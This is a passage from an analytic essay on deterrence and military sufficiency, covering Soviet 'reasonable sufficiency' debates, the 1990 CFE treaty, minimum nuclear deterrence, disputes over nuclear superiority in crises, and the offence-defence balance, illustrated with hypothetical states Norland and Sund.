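Kokoshin and Larionov dealt with this problem in a second article in 1988, which set out four models of how the two alliances might face each other. The article used the Soviet terms for three scales of fighting: "tactical" for individual battles, "operational" for campaigns by large formations, and "strategic" for the war as a whole. The table follows McConnell's account.

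| Model | First response to an attack | Limit of the counterattack | Largest scale of offensive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack at once | Complete defeat of the enemy | Strategic | Soviet strategy in the 1930s and from 1945 to 1987 |
| 2 | Defend, giving up ground if necessary | Complete defeat of the enemy on its own territory | Strategic | Kursk, 1943 |
| 3 | Defend | The pre-war border | Operational | Khalkhin-Gol, 1939 |
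| 4 | Defend | Local counterattacks | Tactical | None |

At Khalkhin-Gol the Soviet army stopped a Japanese invasion of Mongolia, drove the invaders out, and did not pursue them across the border. The first model is "defensive" only in that the other side starts the war. Under the fourth model, neither alliance would have the forces to win anything larger than a battle.

The Pact's leaders had agreed in Berlin that their forces would begin a war by defending, but had not settled what those forces would do next. Most military strategists wanted to keep the Kursk model, while a group of retired officers and civilian analysts preferred Khalkhin-Gol. Kokoshin and Larionov, who in 1987 had thought Kursk met the standard of reasonable sufficiency, changed sides. In September 1988 Kokoshin told an interviewer that their earlier view had been accurate three months before but was already out of date.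 In March 1989 he told a US House committee that each side should aim to restore the pre-war situation without crossing the other's border.

The dispute was about the army's size and equipment as well as its plans. An army that means to finish a war in Germany needs large armoured reserves and plenty of bridging equipment, while one that stops at the border can manage with less. NATO could not rely on a war plan that Moscow might change in a few weeks, but it could count tanks and bridging equipment.

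The Pact's official long-term aim was the fourth model, which it hoped to reach by negotiation in three stages:

- From 1991 to 1994, the alliances would eliminate the imbalances in tanks, artillery and other major weapons, and reduce their forces to 10 to 15% below NATO's existing level.
- From 1994 to 1997, each would cut a further 25%, or roughly 500,000 men.
- From 1997 to 2000, they would make more cuts and reorganise what remained for defence only.

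If NATO's starting level was 100, the two sides would be equal throughout, at 85 to 90 after the first stage and about 64 to 68 after the second. Snyder (1988) also reports that the official Pact position was that both sides should reduce to equal minimum levels. The fourth model would therefore have made each alliance safe against an equal rival, but it gives no reason to think either would have been safe against a much larger one.

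McConnell noticed that neither Kokoshin nor Larionov explained how to build an army that can defend but not attack, given that most weapons can do both. He also noted that the proposals covered only standing armies. A country with a small army and millions of trained reservists could become a dangerous attacker after a few months of mobilisation. Yazov and the new Chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, wanted to keep conscription because two-year service produces many trained reservists. Aleksei Arbatov preferred a volunteer army and was not worried about reserves, because he did not want to prepare for a long war.

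### How few nuclear weapons?

The Committee of Soviet Scientists, a group that included physicists and arms-control specialists, published a study of deep cuts in 1987, in which Kokoshin took part. It concluded that the nuclear balance could be stable with about 600 single-warhead missiles on each side. This would have meant a reduction of roughly 95%. The committee favoured mobile missiles because they are hard to find.

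Single-warhead missiles reduce the incentive to strike first, even if the total number of warheads stays the same. Suppose that an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile, and knows where all the missiles are. If each side has 600 single-warhead missiles, the attacker can use its entire force and destroy only 300, leaving its victim with 300 to retaliate with. If each side instead puts its 600 warheads on 60 missiles, ten to a missile, the attacker needs only 120 warheads to destroy all 60 and has 480 left.

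The calculation assumes that the two sides are equal. An attacker with 1,200 warheads could destroy all 600 single-warhead missiles if it could find them. If it can't find them because they are mobile, their survival depends on concealment, as with Burke's submarines, rather than on there being 600 of them. The committee's figure is best understood as an estimate of how far both sides could safely cut their forces while staying equal.

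Kortunov came closer to proposing true minimum deterrence. In about 1989, he and a deputy director of his institute, who was also a KGB general, suggested in an article that the Soviet Union might unilaterally cut its arsenal to 500 warheads. Kortunov called the article provocative and recalled that the military "went after us". Karaganov also supported cuts but opposed Gorbachev's goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, which he thought impractical and against Russia's interests.

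### The generals' answer

Senior officers accepted the new vocabulary but preferred the terms "defensive sufficiency" or "sufficiency for defence". Yazov defined it as the quantity and quality of conventional forces that could reliably ensure the collective defence of the socialist countries. This minimum rises if NATO grows, so the Soviet Union could not safely reduce its forces unless NATO did too. Yazov and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Chief of the General Staff until late 1988, therefore wanted reductions to be mutual. McConnell found little sign that the generals rejected the Khalkhin-Gol model in principle if it came from a negotiated agreement, but they fought hard against unilateral cuts.

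The generals' reasoning was stronger than the civilians tended to admit. They could point to 1941, when Stalin tried so hard to avoid war that he left the army unready for it. One Soviet military writer whom Legro discusses drew this lesson. Akhromeyev said the doctrine had two goals, to prevent war and to provide a reliable defence. These can conflict in a crisis, because preparing for an attack may help provoke one. The generals' position was weak because it set no upper limit on forces. If each side bases its requirement on the other's forces and adds a safety margin, both requirements keep rising.

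There was less disagreement about nuclear forces. Yevgeny Primakov, a leading civilian adviser, said that the "qualitative" side of parity, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, now mattered most, but that the quantitative side was still important. Kokoshin himself thought a stable balance required the ability to hit a wide range of military targets in retaliation. McConnell found no difference between this idea of parity and the one the Soviet Union had held since 1977.

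Soviet military writers had, if anything, become more interested in counterforce. A 1988 book by three prominent theorists made "repelling an opponent's aerospace attack" the first task of the armed forces. For the navy, that meant tracking American missile submarines in peacetime and attacking them all at the start of a war to reduce the damage from American retaliation. Soviet civilians played down the book to Westerners. But one of them, Aleksandr Savel'ev, wrote in the Soviet press that its list of tasks guided the armed forces' planning. If he was right, the Soviet Union was giving up offensive options in Europe while still looking for ways to disarm the United States.

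A Soviet officer whom McConnell quotes argued that keeping the strategic balance made it possible to reduce forces at lower levels. Soviet leaders could risk a smaller army because they still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

### What the Soviet Union gave up

At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and bridging units.

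The kind of unit withdrawn mattered as much as the number of men. Western analysts thought that withdrawing tank divisions and bridging equipment would sharply reduce the Soviet ability to launch a deep offensive at short notice. Almost nobody had expected Gorbachev to make cuts unilaterally. Karaganov recalled that only three or four people in the Soviet debate had supported doing so, and that Westerners had ridiculed them.

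But the Soviet Union had been well ahead in Europe, so it was giving up part of a lead there, not parity. In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published its own count, which gave it 59,470 tanks in Europe to NATO's 30,690. NATO had recently counted 51,500 on the Pact's side and about 16,400 on its own, which rather supports Karaganov's view of the balance. Even by the Pact's figures, it would have about 49,000 tanks after Gorbachev's cut, or 1.6 for each NATO tank. The cuts are evidence that a leading power can give up part of its lead, but they do not directly test whether a weaker power can live with inferiority.

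The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, removed the rest of the lead. It set equal ceilings on the conventional weapons that the two groups of states could hold between the Atlantic and the Urals, and lower ceilings for any single state.

| Weapon | Limit for each group of states | Limit for any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
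| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

By the Pact's 1989 count, the limit on tanks required the Pact to give up about two-thirds of its tanks and NATO about one-third. As the civilians wanted, the treaty covered the weapons an army needs to seize territory quickly. But it also followed the generals' view by making parity at a lower level a legal requirement and each side's cuts conditional on the other's. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

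This legal parity soon meant little. Kramer's *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance* recounts how the Pact's leaders renewed their alliance in April 1985 for another thirty years, but the political transformation of Eastern Europe in 1989 and 1990 left it without a purpose, and its members disbanded it in 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December. Its successor states divided the Soviet share of the weapons, and Russia's portion was 6,400 tanks in the treaty area, less than a third of NATO's limit.

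### Why Gorbachev did it

The economy is the most obvious explanation. Growth in Soviet defence spending had already slowed from 4 or 5% a year to about 2% after 1976, according to the Kennan Institute's *Soviet Defense Policy* (1989), a report on a conference of Western specialists. Gorbachev inherited a stagnant economy and wanted to invest in civilian industry. *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), an American intelligence assessment, describes reasonable sufficiency as useful for "his squeeze on the defense sector". It also suggests that the squeeze was feasible at first because heavy investment in the late 1970s and early 1980s had already given the arms industry the capacity to make most of the weapons the military expected to need until 1989.

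McConnell suspected a military motive behind the economic one. In 1983 President Reagan had announced a missile defence programme that would rely partly on weapons in space. McConnell thought Soviet leaders had concluded that they could not compete in such technology without a modern computer industry, which they could build only by moving money out of the army. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, said that a state's security now depended less on its stock of weapons than on its ability to create new ones. The Soviet Union had cut its forces to help the economy before, in the 1920s, after the Second World War and under Khrushchev, and had later rearmed. If McConnell was right, Soviet leaders were accepting temporary military inferiority so that they could catch up later.

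Karasik and Nichols (1989) emphasise domestic politics. Their RAND paper, *Novoe myshlenie and the Soviet military*, argues that Soviet leaders used the concept to divide the military and weaken its resistance to changes in doctrine and spending. In Karasik and Nichols's view, this had partly worked, since the defence ministry and General Staff seemed to have lost their monopoly on defence policy. Karaganov's remark about leverage fits this account well, and so does the vagueness of the term, which let Gorbachev decide what it meant as he went along.

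Economic pressure and political tactics don't fully explain why Gorbachev went so far. Brezhnev's government also had economic problems, and it slowed the growth of military spending without giving up its lead in Europe. Gorbachev seems to have believed that Soviet restraint would make the West less hostile. Snyder considered his explicit acceptance of mutual security the most significant part of his thinking. Karaganov and Kortunov, who were candid about their own motives, took him to be more of a believer, and Karaganov thought he was well ahead of most of the people around him. The best evidence is that in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. He would hardly have given up that buffer if he had still expected the West to invade.

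The opposite explanation, which Scott gave in March 1988, is that the talk of a defensive doctrine was mostly for show. He noted that the Soviet Union had called itself defensive when it attacked Finland in 1939 and Afghanistan in 1979, and that a 1987 textbook applied the word only to the political side of doctrine. This view was reasonable at the time, since Soviet forces had hardly changed yet. But the unilateral cuts that Gorbachev announced nine months later, and then the treaty, are strong evidence against it for conventional forces. It holds up better for nuclear weapons, because Soviet counterforce planning continued.

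These explanations are partly compatible. *The Soviet Union's "New Defensive Doctrine" and the Changing Face* (Mikolashek, 1990) traces the doctrine to two developments that began separately: Gorbachev's economic reforms and a change in how Soviet officers thought about nuclear and conventional war. Because Gorbachev was short of money, he had a reason to listen to people who told him that the Soviet Union was safer than his generals claimed, and those people may also have been right.

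It is hard to tell from five years of history whether they were right. No one attacked the Soviet Union between 1986 and 1991, but no one had attacked it in the previous forty years either, when its forces were larger. Its collapse does not show that sufficiency failed, because the state fell to economic and political crises and nationalist movements that a bigger army in East Germany would not have prevented.

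The years after 1991 are a slightly better test, because Russia was by then much weaker than NATO in conventional weapons. NATO did not attack it, which is consistent with a relative floor somewhere below a third, but also with Karaganov's belief that the West had never meant to invade. Russia also still had thousands of nuclear warheads, which would probably have deterred an invasion however weak its conventional forces were.

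## The case that relative strength still decides

Wohlstetter wrote "The Delicate Balance of Terror" to dispute the belief, held by many Western politicians and strategists in the late 1950s, that nuclear weapons had already made a major war almost impossible. They often repeated the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's comparison of the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, neither able to kill the other without risking its own life.

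### A chain of hard tasks

The six hurdles Wohlstetter listed, from peacetime operation to destroying the target, are especially difficult because solving one often makes another worse. He expected Polaris submarines to survive an attack well, but saw that they might not receive the order to retaliate. Their missiles were also small, which left less room for decoys to confuse Soviet defences. Keeping bombers constantly in the air would protect them too, but it was so expensive that the Air Force could afford fewer of them, and a smaller force would have more trouble getting past interceptors. On average, about 4% of American bombers were in the air at any time, including those without bombs, though many people believed the figure was a third.

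The defender could not rely on numbers either. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet intercontinental missile perhaps 16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's advantage at about ten to one. The cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a weapon divided by what the other side spent to add it, was therefore about 0.1. At that ratio Norland, which is also richer, can destroy Sund's unprotected bombers for about a tenth of what Sund paid for them.

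Norland can also raise the number of warheads that must arrive by building shelters. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons would kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters. If the inhabitants had shelters that could withstand 100 pounds per square inch, it would take about 60, and with deep rock shelters it might take more than a thousand. So *K* can rise even if the list of cities stays the same. But shelters protect only people who have time to reach them, and they don't save the factories and houses above, so this objection is weaker against a force that threatens industry.

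Deterrence is hardest for small states near a strong enemy. Wohlstetter calculated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against nearby bases as against American ones, with more than twice the accuracy. The French general Pierre Gallois had argued that a country with 400 underground launch sites would be safe because an attacker would need 5,000 to 25,000 missiles to destroy them, or at least 12 per site. If more accurate missiles reduced that to two per site, 800 would be enough. Wohlstetter accepted that a minor power could deter with less retaliation than a superpower, but doubted that many minor powers could guarantee even that.

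None of this is an argument for parity. Wohlstetter wrote that seeking safety through "brute numbers" was unlikely to be viable, although the editors of the magazine edition of his essay concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". He wanted retaliatory forces to be protected. He argued that two sides that can each disarm the other by shooting first are like gunfighters in a Western, for whom waiting is extremely risky, but that neither has much reason to shoot if both can retaliate whatever happens. An advocate of minimum deterrence can accept all of this and spend the money on submarines and communications.

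### Limited attacks and allies

Suppose that Sund has paid for this protection, and Norland knows that all 200 of Sund's warheads would survive an attack. Norland's army then seizes one small province of Sund and stops. If Sund destroys Norland's cities in response, Norland will destroy Sund's. Sund would be giving up the whole country to punish the seizure of a small part of it, and Norland may well conclude that Sund won't do that.

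The United States had the same difficulty in the 1950s with "massive retaliation", its threat to answer even local aggression with a large nuclear attack. Wohlstetter thought the threat was no longer believable once the Soviet Union could strike back. He wrote that deterring a general war was necessary but could not deal with limited provocations.

This leaves a stronger state some room to use its army against a nuclear-armed rival, though perhaps not much. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional victory. The state has to hold back enough to avoid a nuclear reply, which makes winning harder. Its target can also adopt an "asymmetric escalation" posture, which makes a conventional attack more likely to lead to nuclear war. The article therefore concludes that successful coercion of this kind should be rare.

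Burke's answer was to spend less on nuclear forces to leave money for limited wars. Wohlstetter, too, wanted better conventional forces, and thought new anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles might help. This is a good answer, but it changes what a state can expect from minimum deterrence. A number of warheads that doesn't depend on Norland's size may be enough to protect Sund's existence, but Sund needs an army to protect the province, and how large that army must be depends on the size of Norland's army. Waltz would object that Norland could never be sure the war would stay limited. That doubt probably deters more strongly as the stakes rise, so it protects a capital better than an uninhabited island.

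Allies are harder still to protect by threatening retaliation, because the state making the threat hasn't itself been attacked. By 1958, according to Wohlstetter, Europeans had begun to doubt that the United States would sacrifice its own cities for theirs. One remedy is to aim at the enemy's weapons. If an American attack could destroy most Soviet missiles before launch, the United States would suffer less in the war, and its promise to defend Europe would be easier to believe. This is the main reason for wanting counterforce weapons and superiority even when a state's ability to retaliate is secure.

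Supporters of minimum deterrence reply that this remedy fails against a rival whose forces can survive. If the best possible attack still leaves a hundred Soviet warheads, a president who was unwilling to risk American cities will probably remain unwilling. Wohlstetter thought reducing the damage was worthwhile in itself, since it might mean 120 million American survivors instead of 50 million. He was surely right that this would matter enormously in an accidental war, but it is much less clear that it would make a president willing to start a war for an ally.

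### Why nuclear states kept competing

The superpowers kept competing after each had a modest survivable nuclear force. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press treat this as evidence that such a force is not enough. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* places them among several scholars who find that states have constantly tried to make their rivals' nuclear forces less survivable.

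Lieber and Press argue that leaders have good reason not to regard a nuclear stalemate as permanent. Leaders can't be sure how much retaliation will deter an enemy, or whether the enemy is close to finding their hidden weapons. If a stalemate can be broken, it makes sense to try to break it and to guard against a rival doing the same. In 2006 the two modelled an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces, which had decayed since the Cold War, and concluded that it had a good chance of destroying all of them. Since then, satellites and other sensors have made hidden weapons easier to look for.

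One reply is that governments often buy weapons they don't need. The Air Force and the Navy each wanted a larger share of the budget, and Soviet generals predicted disaster whenever they wanted more money. This explains part of the arms race, but not why both superpowers put so much effort into tracking submarines, which they did because someone had decided that the other side's retaliation could be reduced. A better reply is that neither side ever became confident enough to attack. Both started with large resources and first-rate scientists, yet decades of expensive effort gave neither a usable first strike. But both could afford to keep responding to each other, and a much poorer state might have lost the contest.

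Payne and Schlesinger (2013) challenge the doctrine's assumptions on other grounds in *Minimum Deterrence*. Keith Payne, who directed the study and heads the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argues that nobody can know in advance how much force will be enough. Leaders differ in what they value and how much risk they will take, so a force that deters one may fail to deter another.

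The Soviet experience gives this argument some support. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether a threat to kill 10 million Russians would therefore be sufficient. Wohlstetter also pointed out that an attacker compares the risks of striking with the risks of *not* striking. A government that expects to be attacked tomorrow, or to lose its empire in a revolt, may accept losses it would otherwise find unthinkable. *K* can therefore rise sharply in a crisis, when the deterring state has no time to build more weapons.

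Uncertainty about *K* is a good reason for a margin of safety, but not for any particular number, because someone who doesn't know whether 200 warheads are enough doesn't know whether 2,000 are either. Extra weapons can also make an opponent harder to deter. If Norland's new missiles threaten Sund's retaliatory force, Sund has more to fear from waiting. Wohlstetter made this criticism of putting vulnerable American missiles close to the Soviet Union, where they could strike first but probably could not survive an attack and retaliate.

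His more practical objection to treaties that limit both sides to very small forces was that cheating would matter more. If each side keeps 3,000 warheads, one that hides another 100 adds about 3% to its arsenal. If each keeps 100, hiding another 100 doubles it. How much this matters again depends on how well the other side's weapons are protected. A hundred extra warheads are little use against submarines that nobody can find, but they could be decisive against a hundred missiles in known silos.

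### Who wins nuclear crises?

Deterring an attack is only one use of nuclear weapons. A state might be safe from attack and still have to give way whenever it has a dispute with a stronger one. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of this problem that seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but each can let the danger grow until the other backs down. In a simple version of the reasoning, a state loses *V* if it backs down and *C* if there is a nuclear war. It will stand firm as long as the risk of war is below

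*r* = *V* / *C*

Suppose both states would lose 1 by backing down, but Norland would lose 20 in a war and Sund 40, because Norland has more warheads. Norland will accept a risk of war of up to 5% and Sund only 2.5%, so Sund gives way first. But if Sund cares three times as much about the dispute, its limit rises to 7.5% and Norland gives way first. On this account, superiority helps even when both sides can retaliate, but greater resolve can outweigh it.

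The political scientist Charles Glaser doubts that the harm from war differs between the two sides in this way. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, he argues that Kroenig has not overcome the long-standing case that superiority means little once each side can destroy the other. In the formula, if the harm from war is 100 for Norland and 110 for Sund, their limits are 1% and 0.9%, and almost any difference in resolve will matter more than that gap. Bundy's argument about ten cities makes the same point. Kroenig must assume that leaders care whether they lose more people than the enemy does, while Glaser's side must assume that either figure would horrify them.

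Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied "compellent" threats, demands backed by a threat of force that another state change its behaviour, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises, divided into 26 pairs of nuclear-armed states, 1946–2001 | About 200 compellent threats, 1918–2001 |
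| Comparison | The side with more warheads and the side with fewer | Challengers with and without nuclear weapons |
| Success | A state achieved its basic goals | The target gave in to the demand |
| Finding | The superior side succeeded 53% of the time, the inferior side 15% | Nuclear-armed challengers did no better than others |

The percentages in Kroenig's column don't add up to 100 because in many crises neither side got what it wanted. He says he began the research expecting superiority to make no difference.

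Sechser and Fuhrmann give two reasons why nuclear threats work poorly for coercion. Nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory, so the target needn't fear that the challenger will take what it is demanding. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the challenger far more than most disputes justify. Similar reasons explain why a small state's nuclear threat won't protect a province, but here they help the small state, because Norland's 3,000 warheads are a poor tool for making Sund hand the province over.

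Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. In 1964 American aircraft took Belgian paratroopers to the Congo, where they rescued hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. The Soviet Union objected, and Kroenig's data list the episode as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann, whose own data would exclude the case, point out in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), a post on the blog The Duck of Minerva, that the United States had demanded nothing and the Soviet Union had conceded nothing.

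Kroenig replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that limiting the data to demands for change also creates problems. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was trying to change the situation if the starting point is after the Soviet missiles arrived, but to preserve it if the starting point is before. He argued that if nobody can classify the best-known nuclear crisis, it is safer to include every serious confrontation.

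How Kroenig counts allies also affects his result. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union got its way against the United States, which had far more warheads. As a single event, this counts against his theory. But he also paired the Soviet Union with Britain and with France, which both had fewer warheads than it did, and recorded each pair from both sides. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, this turned one failure for superiority into four observations in its favour, although the American arsenal protected both countries. They report that the effect disappears once alliances are taken into account. Kroenig replied by citing the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt and clearly was not protecting them with its arsenal. That is a fair point about Suez, but it hardly justifies ignoring American weapons in the Berlin crisis.

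Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-analysed Kroenig's data in a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority* (2013). His 52 observations describe only 26 pairs, each recorded twice, so they contain less independent information than they seem to. Kroenig had tried to allow for this, but a data error grouped the observations into 17 clusters instead of 26. In his original analysis, the chance of seeing a relationship this strong if superiority had no effect was about 0.3%. Correcting the error raised it to about 4%, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to about 7%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Leaving out a single crisis, such as Afghanistan in 1979, could also push it above that cutoff.

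Some of the classifications were also doubtful. The data included France in 1961 but listed it as having no usable nuclear weapons. They also ranked the Indian and Pakistani arsenals by size, even though estimates of the two overlapped.

Higgins and colleagues found that the ability to retaliate after a first strike predicted success more consistently than having more warheads did. This finding favors minimum deterrence, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises, and that warning applies to their own finding too.

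Kroenig noticed that in 10 of 29 versions of Sechser and Fuhrmann's analysis, having nuclear weapons made a challenger significantly *less* likely to succeed. He took this as a sign of bad data. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that leaders of weak states have reasons to resist powerful challengers, such as building a reputation and winning support at home.

Another possible explanation is that the easy cases never get into the data. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that both sides of the debate drew unwarranted conclusions because most studies don't adequately account for strategic selection, in which states choose which threats to make and which to resist. Suppose a nuclear-armed state has 100 disputes. In 60 the other side gives way quietly, and in the remaining 40 the state makes a public threat, which works 8 times. The data will show a success rate of 20%, although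 the state got its way in 68 disputes. A state without nuclear weapons might win only 20 of its 100 disputes quietly and 24 of the other 80 by threats. Its recorded success rate would be 30%, although it won only 44 disputes. In this example nuclear weapons are a large advantage, but the recorded success rates make them look like a handicap.

The two studies may not conflict. CNAS (2014), an American research institute, suggested that nuclear weapons could be poor tools of coercion in general while superiority still mattered in the rarer crises between nuclear powers, where the risk of nuclear war is higher. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that such crises work in different ways, so it is unsurprising that the results change with the choice of cases.

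Even if Kroenig is right, his finding weakens the case for minimum deterrence less than it first seems to. None of his 20 crises ended in a nuclear attack on the weaker side. States with fewer warheads lost disputes over Berlin, Cuba or the Middle East, but they kept their independence. We would expect this if a minimum arsenal protects a state's survival and relative strength helps to settle lesser disputes. The finding counts more heavily against the hope that a small arsenal would also give a state an equal say in those disputes.

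### Two rivals at once

The American debate about how much is enough has recently turned to facing Russia and China together. In 2023 the bipartisan Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States recommended that American nuclear forces allow for possible combined aggression by both. It no longer assumed that a force large enough for Russia would be enough for China as well.

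A planner who targets China's weapons needs more warheads as China builds more of them. If China adds 300 missile silos and the United States wants to aim two warheads at each, the United States needs 600 more warheads. It would not need these extra warheads if its list of targets did not grow with China's arsenal.

Under minimum deterrence, a country with a second enemy needs more weapons. If the United States used all its surviving weapons against Russia, it would have nothing left to deter China, so it needs enough for both. By Bundy's standard of ten cities, if half the force survived an attack, the United States would need 50 warheads instead of 25, however many warheads China built. A joint attack might destroy more weapons in silos or at air bases, but it would add little danger to submarines that neither enemy can find.

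Three hostile states can all have survivable minimum forces, but they cannot all have parity if that means matching their rivals' combined total. By SIPRI's estimates, Russia and China together have about 1,300 more usable warheads than the United States. If the United States matched their total, Russia could reasonably want to match the combined total of the United States and China. Suppose the three states have *a*, *b* and *c* warheads, and the first two each insist on parity. Then *a* must be at least *b* + *c*, and *b* must be at least *a* + *c*. Both can be true only if *c* is zero.

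The stronger American argument for more weapons concerns allies. If the United States were fighting Russia in Europe, China might take the opportunity to attack in Asia. The commission warned that without enough conventional forces for both regions, the United States would have to rely more on nuclear weapons. A small nuclear force aimed at cities would be a poor substitute for those forces, because the United States would be threatening to risk its own cities over a limited war across the Pacific.

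## Whether defence can be made stronger than attack

Even if 200 warheads protect Sund from annihilation, it needs an army to hold its border province. That army can safely be smaller than Norland's only if holding ground or assets is easier or cheaper than taking them, a condition called defence dominance. Jervis's "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" is the classic account of when this condition holds and what follows from it.

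### Jervis's four worlds

One of the two questions Jervis thought especially important is whether offence or defence has the advantage. This depends partly on whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, a ratio that mainly affects arms races. It also depends on whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces both sides already have, which mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

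The other question is whether a state's neighbours can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. The possible answers give four worlds.

| Which side has the advantage? | Can others tell defensive forces from offensive ones? | What Jervis expected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | No | Doubly dangerous, because even peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors | Roughly, Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it |
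| Defence | No | Some mutual fear, but all can be fairly secure | Most periods of history |
| Offence | Yes | Aggression is possible, but other states get some warning | A hypothetical world in which missile submarines are easy to find |
| Defence | Yes | Doubly stable | A world in which both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can find |

Sufficiency is possible where defence has the advantage. If Norland can also tell a defensive army from an offensive one, Sund can strengthen its border without causing alarm. If Norland can't, Sund can still hold out with a smaller army, but Norland may misread what the army is for. Where offence has a large advantage, a purely defensive army would be too expensive for Sund, even if Norland could see that it was defensive.

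Governments can easily misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914, European leaders expected another short, decisive war like Bismarck's, so they thought it vital to move first. But trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis believed Europe could have been doubly stable in those years if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. Britain and France then expected defence to dominate the next war, but Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

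### How far below parity a state can be

In the 1980s, advocates of "non-offensive defence" wanted armies that could repel an invasion but not carry one out. Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe* reports the view of one of them, the Danish researcher Anders Boserup, that stability has little to do with parity and depends much more on both sides being stronger in defence than in offence. He called this "mutual defensive superiority" in Boserup and Neild's *The Foundations of Defensive Defence* (1990), a collection to which Kokoshin and Larionov also contributed. The condition for mutual safety is

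Sund's defence > Norland's offence, and Norland's defence > Sund's offence

Two invented cases show why this differs from parity.

| | Norland's offence | Norland's defence | Sund's offence | Sund's defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal armies built to attack | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 | Whoever attacks wins |
| Unequal armies built to defend | 90 | 250 | 40 | 110 | Neither can attack successfully |

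The condition also gives the size of the relative floor. Suppose an attacker needs *m* times the defender's strength to win. Sund, with strength *S*, is safe from Norland, with strength *N*, as long as

*N* / *S* < *m*, or equivalently *S* > *N* / *m*

Sund therefore needs at least a fraction *f* = 1/*m* of Norland's strength. If *m* is 3, that is one third. Sund is safe with 40% of Norland's strength, because Norland's army is then 2.5 times as strong as its own, but not with 30%, when Norland's army is 3.3 times as strong.

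This floor is well below parity, but it rises and falls with the rival's force. If Norland has 300 units of force and Sund has 120, Sund has 40% of Norland's force. If Norland then grows to 400, Sund drops to 30% and falls below the floor, even though its own force has not shrunk. If instead Norland grows from 300 by 10% a year and Sund from 120 by 2%, Sund falls below the floor in the third year. Better defences that raised *m* to 5 would delay this by more than six years, but would not prevent it.

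The three-to-one figure comes from an old military rule of thumb about breaking through at one point, so it is a poor guide to whole wars. If Sund spreads its 120 units evenly over ten sectors, each sector has 12. Norland can attack one sector with 40 units, only 13% of its army, and outnumber the defenders there by more than three to one. Sund therefore also needs reserves, obstacles and enough warning to move troops to the right place.

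At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, Japan accepted something like a relative floor by agreeing to a navy three-fifths the size of the American one. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. An American fleet attacking Japan would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases while Japanese submarines and light warships weakened it. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

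The two governments soon disagreed about the number. At the London conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70% in heavy cruisers, and its spokesman said that an American refusal to go above 60% would look like a wish to keep the option of attacking. In effect, he was putting *m* between 1.4 and 1.7. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. The arrangement also depended on both countries being content with what they had. Japan, the weaker naval power, attacked in 1941, after the treaties had lapsed.

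### Telling a defensive army from an offensive one

The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, a veteran of the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its border with France.

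Advocates of non-offensive defence replied that whole armies should be judged, rather than single weapons. In one German design, small infantry units and supply depots would cover the country like a web, and a few armoured units would move within it like spiders. Because the armoured units depended on the web, they would be very mobile at home but nearly helpless abroad. Giving up long-range transport and striking power would also free money for defence.

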